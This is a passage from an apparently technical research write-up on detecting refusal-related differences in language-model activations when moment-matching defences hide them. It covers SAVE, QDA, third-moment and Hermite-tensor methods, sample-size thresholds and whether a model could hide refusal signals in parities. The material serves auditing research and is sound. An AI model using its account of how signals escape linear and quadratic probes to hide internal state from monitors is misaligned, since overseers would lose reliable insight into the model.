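SAVE ignores a direction $u$ only if both of these matrices send it to zero. Subtracting one equation from the other gives $Du = 0$, and substituting that back gives $\delta^{\top}u = 0$. SAVE's subspace is therefore spanned by $\delta$, the difference in means, and the columns of $D$, the difference in covariances. The linearity and constant-variance conditions are needed only to show that this span lies inside the central subspace.

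The columns of $D$ can reveal differences that no single coordinate shows. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ both have variance 1 in both groups, with a correlation of 0.5 in the harmful group and −0.5 in the harmless group. Comparing variances one coordinate at a time shows no difference between the groups, but SAVE gives every direction in the plane of $x_1$ and $x_2$ the value 0.25.

SAVE can detect more kinds of difference than SIR, but Li and Wang describe it as worse at picking up simple trends, as does *Likelihood-based Sufficient Dimension Reduction* (Cook and Forzani, 2008). With two groups, a simple trend is a gap between the averages. An auditor who doesn't know which kind of difference a defence has left should run both methods.

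### Other methods built on the same two moments

The difference of covariances uses $D$ without squaring it. In the example, it equals 1.75 − 0.25 = 1.5 along $x_1$ and zero elsewhere. Unlike SAVE, it cannot detect a gap in the means when the covariances agree. Principal Hessian directions, which averages $zz^{\top}$ with each prompt weighted by its centred label, gives the same matrix up to a constant factor when the means are equal.

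Directional regression, the method that Li and Wang introduced, compares prompts in pairs. Draw two prompts independently, with labels $y$ and $\tilde y$, and let $A(y,\tilde y)$ be the average of $(z - \tilde z)(z - \tilde z)^{\top}$ for that combination of labels. Along a direction that has nothing to do with the label, the average squared difference between two whitened prompts is 2, whichever groups they come from. The method measures departures from 2:

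$$G = E\left[\left(2I - A(y,\tilde y)\right)^2\right]$$

In the example, the average squared difference along $x_1$ is 3.5 for two harmful prompts, 0.5 for two harmless ones and 2 for a mixed pair. The average over all pairs is 2, so harmful and harmless pairs each differ from it by 1.5. Mixed pairs, which make up half of all pairs, match it and contribute nothing, so the value is ½ × 1.5² = 1.125.

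That is exactly twice SAVE's 0.5625. Li and Wang prove that the two methods always recover the same subspace, and attribute directional regression's better accuracy in their simulations to how it combines the means with the covariances. When the means are equal, every term that involves them vanishes and $G = 2M_{\text{SAVE}}$, so an auditor gains nothing by switching from SAVE to directional regression.

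Cook and Forzani take a different route and fit a model. They assume that each group is Gaussian and that the groups differ only within some subspace of a chosen dimension, then look for the subspace that makes the data most probable. Leaving out terms that do not depend on the subspace, the quantity to maximize over $S$ is

$$\frac{n}{2}\log\left|P_S\hat\Sigma P_S\right|_0 - \frac12\sum_y n_y\log\left|P_S\hat V_yP_S\right|_0$$

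Here $\hat\Sigma$ and $\hat V_y$ are the sample covariances of the pooled data and of each group, in the original coordinates, and $|\cdot|_0$ is the product of the nonzero eigenvalues. The expression is large where the pooled data have a larger spread than the groups, measured on a logarithmic scale. In the example, it is about 0.21 per prompt along $x_1$ and zero along every other axis. For categorical labels, Cook and Forzani show that no method in a broad class using only group means and covariances has a smaller error in large samples. Their simulations suggest that moderate departures from normality do little harm.

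Quadratic discriminant analysis (QDA) is a classifier rather than a subspace method, but it uses the same information. Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, write it out for activations, as a score $f(x) = x^{\top}Wx + w^{\top}x + b$ with

$$W = -\tfrac12\left(\Sigma_1^{-1} - \Sigma_0^{-1}\right), \qquad w = \Sigma_1^{-1}\mu_1 - \Sigma_0^{-1}\mu_0$$

where $\mu_y$ and $\Sigma_y$ are the mean and covariance of group $y$, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. If the covariances are equal, $W$ vanishes and the score reduces to LDA. If they are also equal to the identity, it reduces to the difference in means. In the example, the means are zero, so $w$ vanishes, and $W$ has a single nonzero entry: 1.71, multiplying $x_1^2$. This is the rule that flags prompts with $|x_1| > 0.75$. For Gaussian groups like these, no classifier does better.

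| Method | What it measures | Along $x_1$ | Along other axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIR, LDA | Gap between the averages | 0 | 0 |
| SAVE | Squared departure of group covariance from pooled | 0.5625 | 0 |
| Difference of covariances | Harmful minus harmless covariance | 1.5 | 0 |
| Directional regression | Squared departure of pair differences from 2 | 1.125 | 0 |
| Likelihood-based reduction | Gain in log-likelihood per prompt | 0.21 | 0 |
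| QDA | Coefficient of the squared coordinate | 1.71 | 0 |

### How many prompts it takes

These are population values, which an auditor could compute only with unlimited prompts. If the auditor knew in advance to check the $x_1$ axis, 20 prompts per group would be enough, because the variance ratio is 7 and its logarithm would be more than four standard errors from zero. Finding that axis among 2,048 would be harder.

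Suppose the pooled covariance is known, so that the whitening is exact, and look only at the sample covariance of the harmful group. Its true eigenvalues are 1.75 along $x_1$ and 1 in the other 2,047 directions. In a sample of $n$ prompts, noise scatters the eigenvalues that should equal 1, and when the number of dimensions $p$ is comparable to $n$, the scatter is wide. Random-matrix theory gives the point at which the hidden direction emerges from it. This is the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition, a standard result for samples in which both $p$ and $n$ are large. An eigenvalue $\ell$ stands apart from the noise only if

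$$(\ell - 1)^2 > \frac{p}{n}$$

For $\ell = 1.75$ and $p = 2{,}048$, this requires $n > 2{,}048/0.5625 \approx 3{,}641$ prompts. The harmless group, with an eigenvalue of 0.25, has the same threshold because 0.25 is also 0.75 away from 1. Below the threshold, the top eigenvector of the sample covariance is essentially unrelated to $x_1$.

INSEP's evaluation used 864 prompts per group, so noise would produce eigenvalues up to about 6.4 in one group's sample covariance, far above the 1.75 that an auditor is looking for. The sample would also have zero variance in 1,185 directions, so a true variance of 0.25 would not stand out as small. SAVE squares these departures from 1, which gives a true value of 0.5625 for one group, compared with up to about 30 from noise.

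Using both groups lowers the number of prompts required, but not enough. The same theory gives a threshold of about 2,230 prompts per group for the difference between the two sample covariances. No fixed weighting of the two matrices brings it below about 1,820, which is still twice the number available in INSEP. SAVE has its own threshold. It squares each group's errors before adding them, so errors of opposite sign cannot cancel.

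Just above the threshold, the estimated direction is only weakly aligned with the true one. The next table gives the cosine between the true direction and the top eigenvector of the harmful group's covariance, calculated with the standard formula for large samples. A random direction in 2,048 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

| Harmful prompts | Cosine with the true direction |
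|---|---|
| 3,641 or fewer | about 0 |
| 5,000 | 0.42 |
| 10,000 | 0.71 |
| 20,000 | 0.85 |
| 50,000 | 0.94 |

An auditor who can generate or collect prompts can practically obtain tens of thousands. The prompts must be distinct, because rewordings of the same few hundred requests would add much less information than an equal number of different requests.

Someone limited to 864 prompts per group has two ways to proceed, and each depends on an assumption. One is to reduce the dimension first. With 864 prompts, a single group's covariance can reveal the hidden direction in a space of up to 486 dimensions, and in 64 dimensions the estimate's cosine with that direction would be about 0.89. But the usual way to choose the 64 dimensions is principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions with the most variance in the original activations. PCA would discard a refusal direction with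 little variance before the search began, and INSEP's leftover difference appears to lie in low-variance directions.

The other way is regularization, which stabilizes an estimate by pulling it towards something simpler. Zhu and Khalili work in 4,096 dimensions, where a group's sample covariance has no inverse unless there are more prompts than coordinates. They blend it with the pooled covariance and a multiple of the identity, which makes QDA computable. But adding a multiple of the identity doesn't change a matrix's eigenvectors, so that part of the blend cannot reveal a direction that the sample covariance does not show. To lower the threshold, regularization has to add information about the direction, for instance that it involves only a few coordinates.

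The likelihood method does worst in small samples. With fewer prompts than dimensions, one group has zero sample variance along some directions in which the pooled data still vary. The likelihood is infinite there, so the search ends in a direction that reflects only the shortage of data.

### Do real activations differ in spread?

Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, compared the covariances of activations across kinds of text. They took 100 sentences of each kind, averaged the last-layer activations over each sentence, and reduced the result to 50 principal components. The models were GPT-OSS-20B, a text generator, and BERT-large, an older model that reads whole sentences at once. They divided the size of the difference between two covariance matrices by the matrices' average size, so zero means the matrices are identical. They also shuffled the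 labels 1,000 times to estimate what values would arise by chance.

| Texts compared | GPT-OSS-20B | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science and Shakespeare | 1.238 (p < 0.001) | 1.267 (p < 0.001) |
| Information security and theory of computation | 1.268 (p < 0.001) | 1.195 (p < 0.001) |
| Hateful and other election tweets | 0.416 (p = 0.025) | 0.492 (p = 0.130) |

The academic subjects clearly differ in spread as well as in average. The tweets are the closest natural counterpart to matched means because their averages are nearly equal. The evidence that their covariances differ is weak, since one model gives a borderline result and the other gives no evidence of a difference. When each tweet was preceded by an instruction to classify the text, the p-value for GPT-OSS-20B rose to 0.058.

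The test could easily have missed a difference confined to one direction. If the example with variances 1.75 and 0.25 were placed in 50 whitened dimensions, with 100 prompts per group, chance alone would make the squared size of the covariance difference about 51, with a standard deviation of more than 2. The hidden direction would add only 2.25, so a comparison of whole matrices would usually miss it.

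Ponde and colleagues also estimate that differences in covariance account for 93% to 94% of the total divergence between the two kinds of tweet. That figure is weak evidence that the covariances really differ, because covariances estimated in 50 dimensions from 100 sentences would diverge considerably even if the tweets came from the same source.

Zhu and Khalili compared how well classifiers with and without quadratic terms distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. A linear classifier was right 92.9% of the time, and quadratic ones between 88.9% and 94.7%, depending on how many directions the quadratic part could use. Nobody had matched the means in these models, so the linear classifier could use the difference in means, and the quadratic terms had little to add. The result doesn't show how much the quadratic terms would contribute if the means were equal.

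*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) gives cleaner evidence that quadratic terms can matter, using a constructed case. Lee and Kondor hid two variables, each either −1 or 1, in a 64-dimensional space and labelled each point by whether the two were equal. Both groups have the same average, but the correlation between the variables is 1 in one group and −1 in the other. A linear classifier scored 50.1%, and a full quadratic one scored 100%.

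### What a full quadratic classifier costs

Lee and Kondor also measured how the resources a quadratic classifier needs grow with a model's width (the number of coordinates in its activations). A full quadratic classifier has a separate coefficient for every pair of coordinates. They trained classifiers to tell singular from plural words using activations from three small Pythia models.

| Width | Coefficients, full quadratic | Training time | Accuracy, full quadratic | Accuracy, linear | Accuracy, quadratic on 64 PCA components |
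|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 131,841 | 44 minutes | .917 | .919 | .900 |
| 768 | 296,065 | not feasible | – | .926 | .912 |
| 1,024 | 525,825 | not feasible | – | .929 | .855 |

The linear classifiers took at most 84 seconds. A full quadratic classifier would have about 2.1 million coefficients at a width of 2,048 and more than 13 million at 5,120.

"Not feasible" here means that fitting the classifier by adjusting all its coefficients step by step did not finish within the researchers' computing budget. SAVE and the difference of covariances need only the group covariances and one eigenvalue calculation, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds for a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix. When groups differ in spread, an auditor is likely to run out of prompts long before running out of computing power.

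The last column shows the risk of reducing the dimension first. At a width of 1,024, the classifier restricted to 64 components scored .855, against .929 for a linear classifier that used every coordinate. Singular and plural differ mainly in their averages, so the quadratic terms were not needed, and PCA most likely lowered the score by discarding useful directions.

A low-rank quadratic classifier needs fewer coefficients because it builds its quadratic part from a few products of two linear scores. The rule in the example needs one such product, $x_1$ times itself. Lee and Kondor tested the idea on whether a verb agrees in number with its subject, using 60 scores from simpler classifiers as inputs. On new sentences, the AUC was .73 to .76 for a linear classifier, .82 to .87 for a full quadratic one and .90 to .96 for a quadratic one with a single product. The full version had reached at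 least .995 on its training data, so it had largely memorized them, even with only 60 inputs. Fewer coefficients reduce this problem, but a low-rank classifier that starts from raw activations still has to find its directions in a space with thousands of dimensions.

### Where all these methods stop

According to Li and Wang, SAVE and directional regression recover the whole central subspace if the linearity and constant-variance conditions hold and, along every direction in the subspace, either the average or the average square of the activation differs between groups. They call this last requirement mild, and it probably is for data that nobody has tampered with, but a defender who matches moments deliberately violates it. Cook and Forzani also relay a reservation that methods using only means and covariances may fall short when the response rises and falls repeatedly along a direction.

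When the groups have equal covariances as well as equal means, $\delta$ and $D$ are both zero, and each group's covariance after whitening is the identity. The matrices for SIR, SAVE, the difference of covariances and directional regression are then all zero. The likelihood is the same for every subspace, so maximizing it selects none. QDA's score becomes a constant that depends only on how common each group is. This happens however else the groups differ, even when the product of three coordinates, each −1 or 1, determines the label exactly.

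On a real sample, each subspace method would still produce a leading direction, but that direction would be sampling noise. Shuffling the labels and rerunning the method can reveal this, because the result would look similar.

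## Equal averages and equal spread: a three-way parity

SAVE and its relatives find nothing once the two groups have equal covariances as well as equal means. The lopsided coordinate in the opening example met both conditions, but a histogram of that coordinate would show the difference. A three-way parity is harder to detect because the label depends on three coordinates together, while each coordinate and each pair of them has the same distribution in both groups.

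### Eight corners

Let $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ each be −1 or 1, with all eight combinations equally likely. A prompt is harmful if the product $x_1x_2x_3$ is 1 and harmless if it is −1. The remaining coordinates (2,045 in a model of width 2,048) are independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1.

| Group | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_1x_2$ | $x_1x_3$ | $x_2x_3$ | $x_1x_2x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
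| Harmful | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Harmful | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| **Harmful average** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| Harmless | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Harmless | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Harmless | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Harmless | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
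| **Harmless average** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **−1** |

Each harmless corner is a harmful corner with every sign reversed. Reversing the signs leaves a product of two coordinates unchanged but changes the sign of a product of three.

The squares of the hidden coordinates always equal 1, and the noise is independent of everything else. The two groups therefore have equal means and covariances, and every polynomial of degree two or less has the same average in both.

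SIR, SAVE, LDA and QDA all fail here. Logistic regression would learn nothing even with every square and pairwise product as an input, because the result that Singh and colleagues restate for convex losses also applies to those inputs. But three coordinates together determine every label, so the total variation distance between the groups is 1, and a model could in principle refuse perfectly using only those coordinates.

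As in the opening example, a simple cutoff still beats chance: flagging each prompt with $x_1+x_2+x_3<0$ sorts 75% of prompts correctly.

Lee and Kondor tested a three-way parity inside language models. They took three concepts that simple classifiers could read perfectly from the activations of Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m, and used the classifiers' scores to predict the parity of the concepts at six layers of each model. The AUC was .42 to .48 for a linear classifier, at most .68 for a quadratic one and at least .999 for a cubic one. If the moments had matched exactly, the quadratic classifier's AUC would have been about .5. It was probably higher because real concept scores are not exactly −1 or 1. The cubic classifier was given the three concept scores, whereas an auditor would first have to find the three directions.

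### Third moments as a matrix

No other method based only on the means and covariances would help. *Dimension reduction via marginal high moments in regression* (Yin and Cook) shows that, with unlimited data, SAVE is the most comprehensive method that uses only the first two inverse moments (moments of the activation within each group). The next step is to add the third inverse moment. *Estimating central subspaces via inverse third moments* (Yin and Cook, 2003) introduced a method that does this and can find structure that SIR and SAVE miss.

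The third moments of one group form a three-dimensional array of numbers, called a tensor, whose entries are

$$T_{ijk} = E[z_i z_j z_k \mid \text{harmful}]$$

where $z$ is the whitened activation. In the parity example, the harmful tensor has the value 1 in the six positions that use the indices 1, 2 and 3 once each, and 0 everywhere else. The harmless tensor has −1 in those six positions.

Eigenvectors belong to matrices, so the method unfolds the tensor into a wide matrix. Each row stands for one coordinate, and each column stands for a product of two coordinates:

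| | $z_2z_3$ | $z_1z_3$ | $z_1z_2$ | Any other product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $z_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $z_3$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $z_4$ to $z_{2048}$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The full matrix $A$ contains each of these products twice, because $z_2z_3$ and $z_3z_2$ have separate columns. $AA^{\top}$ therefore has eigenvalue 2 along the first three axes and 0 along every other axis, so its eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues span exactly the hidden three-dimensional space. Because the three nonzero eigenvalues are equal, the calculation does not identify the individual axes within that space. Finding them requires a small search in three dimensions.

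*A unified generalization of inverse regression via adaptive column selection* (Jin and Luo, 2024) covers the matrix size and assumptions of the third-moment method. At a width of 2,048, SAVE's matrix has 4,096 columns, one per coordinate for each group. The third-moment matrix has about 8.4 million, one per pair of coordinates for each group. To guarantee that it returns no false directions, the third-moment method needs the linearity and constant-variance conditions, plus a symmetry condition that rules out lopsidedness outside the central subspace.

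Jin and Luo make the problem smaller by selecting columns, since a few of them already span the whole subspace. In the parity example, the three columns in the table are enough. But in high dimensions, their selection procedure assumes that only a few of the original coordinates affect the label, and there is no reason to expect a refusal subspace to involve only a few of a model's coordinates.

Vempala and Xiao (2011), in *Structure from Local Optima*, avoid the wide matrix by looking for directions along which a high moment of the data reaches a local maximum or minimum. Along a unit vector $u$, the third moment of the harmful group is $6u_1u_2u_3$. Its local maxima, each about 1.15, lie in the directions of the four harmful corners, which together span the hidden space. Finding the global optimum of a tensor is intractable in general, but Vempala and Xiao prove that local optima suffice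 when the irrelevant coordinates are Gaussian noise and the relevant ones differ from a Gaussian in some low-order moment, either in the pooled data or in one group.

### Why the Gaussian version is a fairer test

The version with values of −1 and 1 is too easy in two respects. First, an auditor could find the hidden axes without any labels by using independent component analysis (ICA), which searches for directions along which data look least Gaussian. ICA often measures this with excess kurtosis, a fourth-moment statistic that is zero for a Gaussian. According to *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026), a variable that is −1 or 1 with equal probability has an excess kurtosis of −2, the lowest possible value.

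The other is that the position along a single axis determines the label. The sum $x_1+x_2+x_3$ is 3 or −1 for harmful prompts and −3 or 1 for harmless ones. The sum $x_1+x_2-x_3$ also determines the label. These two axes meet only at zero, so no central subspace exists, as in the earlier coin-flip example.

Both problems disappear if $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ are standard Gaussian variables and the label is the sign of $z_1z_2z_3$. The pooled data are then Gaussian in every direction, so ICA has nothing to find, and the central subspace exists and has three dimensions. The means and covariances still match exactly. Among harmful prompts, $z_1z_2z_3$ is always positive and equals $|z_1||z_2||z_3|$, so its average is

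$$\left(E|z|\right)^3 = \left(\frac{2}{\pi}\right)^{3/2} \approx 0.51$$

Among harmless prompts it is −0.51. An auditor who already suspected the three axes could confirm this gap with about two dozen prompts per group.

Replacing the raw third moments with Hermite polynomials helps when searching for unknown axes. These polynomials subtract the part of each product that lower moments already explain. For example, $z_1^2z_2$ becomes $(z_1^2-1)z_2$, and $z_1^3$ becomes $z_1^3-3z_1$, while $z_1z_2z_3$ stays the same. When the means match, the subtraction removes a large source of sampling noise without changing the true difference between the groups.

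Damian, Lee and Bruna (2025), in *The Generative Leap*, arrange these polynomials in a Hermite tensor $h_3(z)$, with each entry divided by $\sqrt{6}$. With $y=1$ for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones, the parity gives

$$E[y\,h_3(z)] = \left(\frac{2}{\pi}\right)^{3/2}\sqrt{6}\;\mathrm{Sym}(w_1\otimes w_2\otimes w_3)$$

Here $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ are the hidden directions, and $\mathrm{Sym}$ averages over the order in which they appear. With only one hidden direction, the auditor can take a shortcut and sum the tensor entries in which two indices agree, which leaves a single vector. For a parity, that sum is zero because the three directions are mutually perpendicular, so the auditor has to unfold the tensor instead.

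### The generative leap exponent

Damian and colleagues turn the order of the first useful moment into a general measure of difficulty. They assume that the activation is standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions and that the label depends on it only through a hidden subspace whose dimension stays fixed as $d$ grows. For each order $k$, define the average Hermite tensor within a group:

$$\zeta_k(y) = E[h_k(z) \mid y]$$

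The first leap is the smallest $k \ge 1$ for which $\zeta_k$ is nonzero for some label. The directions that appear in $\zeta_k$ are then known. We next treat the activation's position along those directions as part of the label, and find the smallest order that gives information about the remaining directions. We repeat this until no directions remain. The generative leap exponent, $k^*$, is the largest order needed at any step.

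At order 1, $\zeta_1$ is the group's mean, which SIR uses. At order 2, when the means are zero, $\zeta_2$ is a constant times the difference between the group's covariance and the identity, which SAVE uses. Bruna and Hsu (2025), in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*, note that with Gaussian activations these moments vary with the label only inside the hidden subspace. Given enough data, false directions of the kind that SIR and SAVE can return therefore don't arise.

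A parity of $r$ coordinates has exponent $r$. A Hermite polynomial of degree less than $r$ leaves out at least one of the hidden coordinates. Without that coordinate's sign, both labels are equally likely whatever the other coordinates are, so the polynomial has the same average in both groups. The product of all $r$ coordinates has degree $r$, and its average differs between the groups. For the three-way parity, a single leap of order 3 reveals all three directions at once.

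Conditioning on $z_1$ can make the problem much easier if the auditor already knows $w_1$, perhaps from an undefended copy of the model. Among prompts with positive $z_1$, the harmful ones are those for which $z_2z_3$ is positive. The correlation between $z_2$ and $z_3$ is then $2/\pi \approx 0.64$ for harmful prompts and $-2/\pi$ for harmless ones. This lowers the exponent from 3 to 2, and SAVE can find both remaining axes.

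Most label rules that theorists study have an exponent of at most 2. Damian and colleagues prove this for polynomials, intersections of half-spaces and networks built from piecewise linear units, and *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) describes the bound as true of almost all common models. An auditor who faces deliberate matching cannot rely on it, because if the pooled activations are Gaussian and the groups have equal means and covariances, $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ are both zero and the exponent is at least 3. However, almost any linear distortion of the hidden coordinates lowers the exponent to 2 or less.

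### From the exponent to a number of prompts

The main result of Damian and colleagues is that the number of samples needed by efficient algorithms grows as

$$n \sim d^{\max(1,\;k^*/2)}$$

The upper bound comes from an algorithm that recovers the subspace from this many samples, up to a constant that does not depend on $d$, without prior knowledge of the label rule. The lower bound applies to tests that are polynomials in the data of degree up to about $(\log d)^2$. If the sample size grows more slowly than $d^{k^*/2}$, no such test can even weakly detect a remaining hidden subspace.

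| Dimensions | Samples, exponent 1 or 2 | Samples, exponent 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 350 |
| 2,048 | 2,048 | 93,000 |
| 4,096 | 4,096 | 262,000 |

These figures leave out the constants, so they show how the requirement grows, but the actual thresholds could be several times larger. In the earlier example with variances of 1.75 and 0.25, the threshold for one group's covariance was 3,641 prompts, not 2,048. INSEP's evaluation estimated directions from 1,728 prompts in total. By the same rule, that would be enough for a three-way parity in at most 144 dimensions.

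For two groups, the algorithm has three steps:

1. Compute the Hermite tensor of each prompt's activation and unfold it into a matrix $\phi(z)$ with $d$ rows and $d^2$ columns.
2. For every pair of different prompts, multiply $\phi(z_i)$ by the transpose of $\phi(z_j)$, and reverse the sign if the prompts belong to different groups.
3. Average the results and take the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

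In symbols, the averaged matrix is

$$U_n = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} y_i\,y_j\,\phi(z_i)\,\phi(z_j)^{\top}$$

Restricting the pairs to different prompts reduces the number of samples needed. The obvious method averages the tensors first and then multiplies the unfolded average by its own transpose, which also pairs each prompt with itself. In those pairs, the product of the labels is $y_i^2 = 1$ for either label, so they add noise but no information about the groups. Damian and colleagues show that including them raises the sample requirement for a three-way parity to $d^{5/3}$, or about 330,000 at 2,048 dimensions.

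Collecting the prompts is harder than doing the calculation, because about 46,000 of them have to be harmful and distinct. Each term in the calculation depends only on the lengths and inner product of two activations, so nobody has to store a matrix with 4.2 million columns. For 93,000 prompts in 2,048 dimensions, the calculation takes roughly $4\times10^{13}$ multiplications, which one modern graphics card can do in under a minute.

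With unlimited computing power, much less data would be enough. Bruna and Hsu explain that trying every candidate subspace and keeping the one that fits best takes a number of samples proportional to $d$ times the subspace's dimension, or about 6,000 for the three-way parity at 2,048 dimensions, again ignoring constants. But checking subspaces on a grid with a spacing of 0.1 would mean testing something like $10^{6{,}000}$ of them. Between roughly 6,000 and 93,000 prompts, the data are sufficient to identify the subspace, but theory suggests that no efficient method can find it.

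Label errors only modestly increase the number of prompts the auditor needs. If 5% of the labels are wrong, the third moment shrinks by a tenth, from 0.51 to 0.46. The signal in $U_n$ depends on the square of this moment, so the auditor needs about 23% more prompts, but the exponent does not change.

### How activations depart from the assumptions

The theorem assumes pooled activations that are Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. Whitening equalizes the variances but does not make the data Gaussian. Bruna and Hsu call the Gaussian assumption a critical drawback of such methods. The standard remedy replaces the Hermite polynomials with functions derived from the data's actual density, but an auditor would first have to estimate that density in thousands of dimensions.

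Extreme values are the most immediate problem, because third moments cube them. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, measured activations of up to about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. Suppose one prompt out of 93,000 accounts for nearly all of a coordinate's variance. Whitening would reduce that prompt's value to about 305, the square root of 93,000. Its cube, divided by 93,000, would still add about 305 to the average of $z_i^3$, hundreds of times the signal of 0.51.

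*Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that outlier values stay in a few fixed coordinates and occur mainly at the first token and at tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. An auditor can therefore avoid many of them by using activations from other tokens, and can clip the rest or rescale each activation vector to length 1.

Li and Subramani's results also bear on the table's row for 50 dimensions. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia models, a very small number of principal components explains 90% or even 95% of the variance. This concentration coincides with the extreme coordinates, which can dominate the total variance while the refusal signal lies among the components that PCA discards. It therefore doesn't show that the problem there is really 50-dimensional. An auditor can rely on 350 prompts instead of 93,000 only if they have some other reason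 to believe that a particular 50-dimensional space contains the hidden one.

Non-Gaussian structure can also help the auditor. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) ran ICA on a million activations per layer from GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, using unlabeled general text. The directions it returned were much less Gaussian than random ones, and many corresponded to recognizable features of the text. With raw activations and the usual convergence check, ICA succeeded on only 2 of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers, compared with 10 after Liu and Han rescaled the activations and relaxed the check.

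Suppose ICA returned 2,048 axes, and three of them were the hidden coordinates in the version with values of −1 and 1. There are about 1.4 billion ways to choose three axes, and a computer can check them all. A wrong choice has about a 1 in $10^{12}$ chance of matching the labels of 40 prompts, so 40 labelled prompts would almost certainly identify the right three. The requirement of 93,000 applies only if the labels alone distinguish the hidden directions from the rest.

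The lower bound also applies only to a certain class of algorithms, though Bruna and Hsu note that this class is wide and includes spectral methods, general moment methods and gradient descent. Damian and colleagues describe bounds of this kind as a strong step towards ruling out every efficient algorithm that tolerates noise. The bounds do not prove that no such algorithm exists, and algorithms that don't tolerate noise can beat them. For example, if every coordinate were −1 or 1 along known axes, each label would give one linear equation in binary arithmetic, and a little over 2,048 prompts would be enough to identify the coordinates in a parity of any size, but a few wrong labels would make this method fail.

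### Could a model keep its refusals in a parity?

A parity can hide the difference between harmful and harmless prompts more easily at a middle layer than at the last one. The step from the last layer's activation to the first reply token is linear, apart from a rescaling. If refusals and answers start with different tokens, the choice between them depends on the sign of a single linear score. A model that always chose correctly would give every harmful prompt a positive score and every harmless prompt a negative one, so the average scores would differ, and so would the group means. The means could be equal at the last layer only if the model sometimes chose wrongly, with a few extreme scores balancing the rest.

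So a model that relied on a three-way parity would have to convert it into a linear signal before its output. The evidence on where models do this is mixed. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) examines models trained to follow a sequence of rearrangements, where parity means whether the result amounts to an even or an odd number of swaps. A linear classifier could recover the parity from fairly early layers onwards in some of these models, but only at the final layer or not at all in others. *Compressed Computation* (2025) cites an observation by Marks that models commonly contain directions that give the two-way parity of a pair of features.

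To hide refusals this way, a defender would have to stop the model from forming such a direction at any layer an auditor might read. An auditor who suspects a parity at one layer should therefore try the difference in means and LDA at later layers before collecting 93,000 prompts.

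## Many matched moments: one unusual direction among thousands

A three-way parity hides the difference between the groups in the way three directions combine. A single direction can hide it too, if harmful prompts have the same mean, variance and third moment along it as harmless ones but a differently shaped distribution. Statisticians study the search for such a direction under the name non-Gaussian component analysis. In the standard version, an activation has the form

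$$x = a\,v + g$$

Here $v$ is the hidden direction, $a$ is a number drawn from a distribution $A$, and $g$ is standard Gaussian noise in all directions perpendicular to $v$. The first few moments of $A$ match those of a standard Gaussian.

### Two bells

Suppose harmless activations are standard Gaussian in all 2,048 directions. Harmful activations are too, except along $v$, where they are an equal mixture of two Gaussians with means 0.9 and −0.9, each with variance 0.19.

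| Moment along $v$ | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.81 + 0.19 = 1 | 1 |
| Third | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | 1.69 | 3 |

The fourth moment of the harmful group is $0.9^4 + 6(0.9^2)(0.19) + 3(0.19^2) \approx 1.69$. SIR, SAVE and the third-moment methods find nothing here, because every moment they use is the same in both groups.

A histogram along $v$ would show two humps for harmful prompts and one for harmless prompts. The best rule on this axis flags prompts whose distance from zero is between 0.56 and 1.66. It flags 74% of harmful prompts and 48% of harmless ones, so it classifies about 63% of an even mix correctly. The total variation distance between the groups is therefore about 0.26. Refusing 95% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones requires a distance of at least 0.9, which by a standard bound would take at least 16 independent directions of this kind.

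### What it costs to find the direction

If an auditor already suspects $v$, about 100 prompts per group are enough, because the gap between 74% and 48% is then four standard errors. Comparing the fourth moments directly would take nearly 1,000 per group, because fourth powers are much noisier than counts.

An auditor who doesn't know $v$ needs more data, however much computing power is available. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) gives a limit that applies to every possible test, including kernel tests. It depends on the chi-squared distance between $A$ and the standard Gaussian $N(0,1)$:

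$$\chi^2 = \int \frac{A(x)^2}{N(x)}\,dx - 1$$

where $N(x)$ is the Gaussian density. For the two bells this is about 0.35. The limit then implies that with fewer than about 740 harmful prompts, any test for an unknown direction has a false-alarm rate and a miss rate that add up to about 0.2 or more.

A few thousand prompts would probably be enough for an exhaustive search. Davis, Díaz and Wang (2021), in *Clustering a mixture of Gaussians with unknown covariance*, analysed this kind of two-bell mixture. Their search tries every way of assigning the harmful prompts to the two bells and keeps the assignment that a linear function of the activations fits best. They proved that this works when the bells are well separated and the number of prompts $n$ is somewhat larger than $d\log n$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. But 3,000 prompts have $2^{3{,}000}$ possible assignments, which is too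 many to try. Searching over directions instead has the same problem, because the number of directions to try grows exponentially with $d$.

Davis and colleagues also give a fast method:

1. Whiten the harmful activations to get vectors $w_i$.
2. Compute a covariance matrix in which each activation's weight depends on its length:

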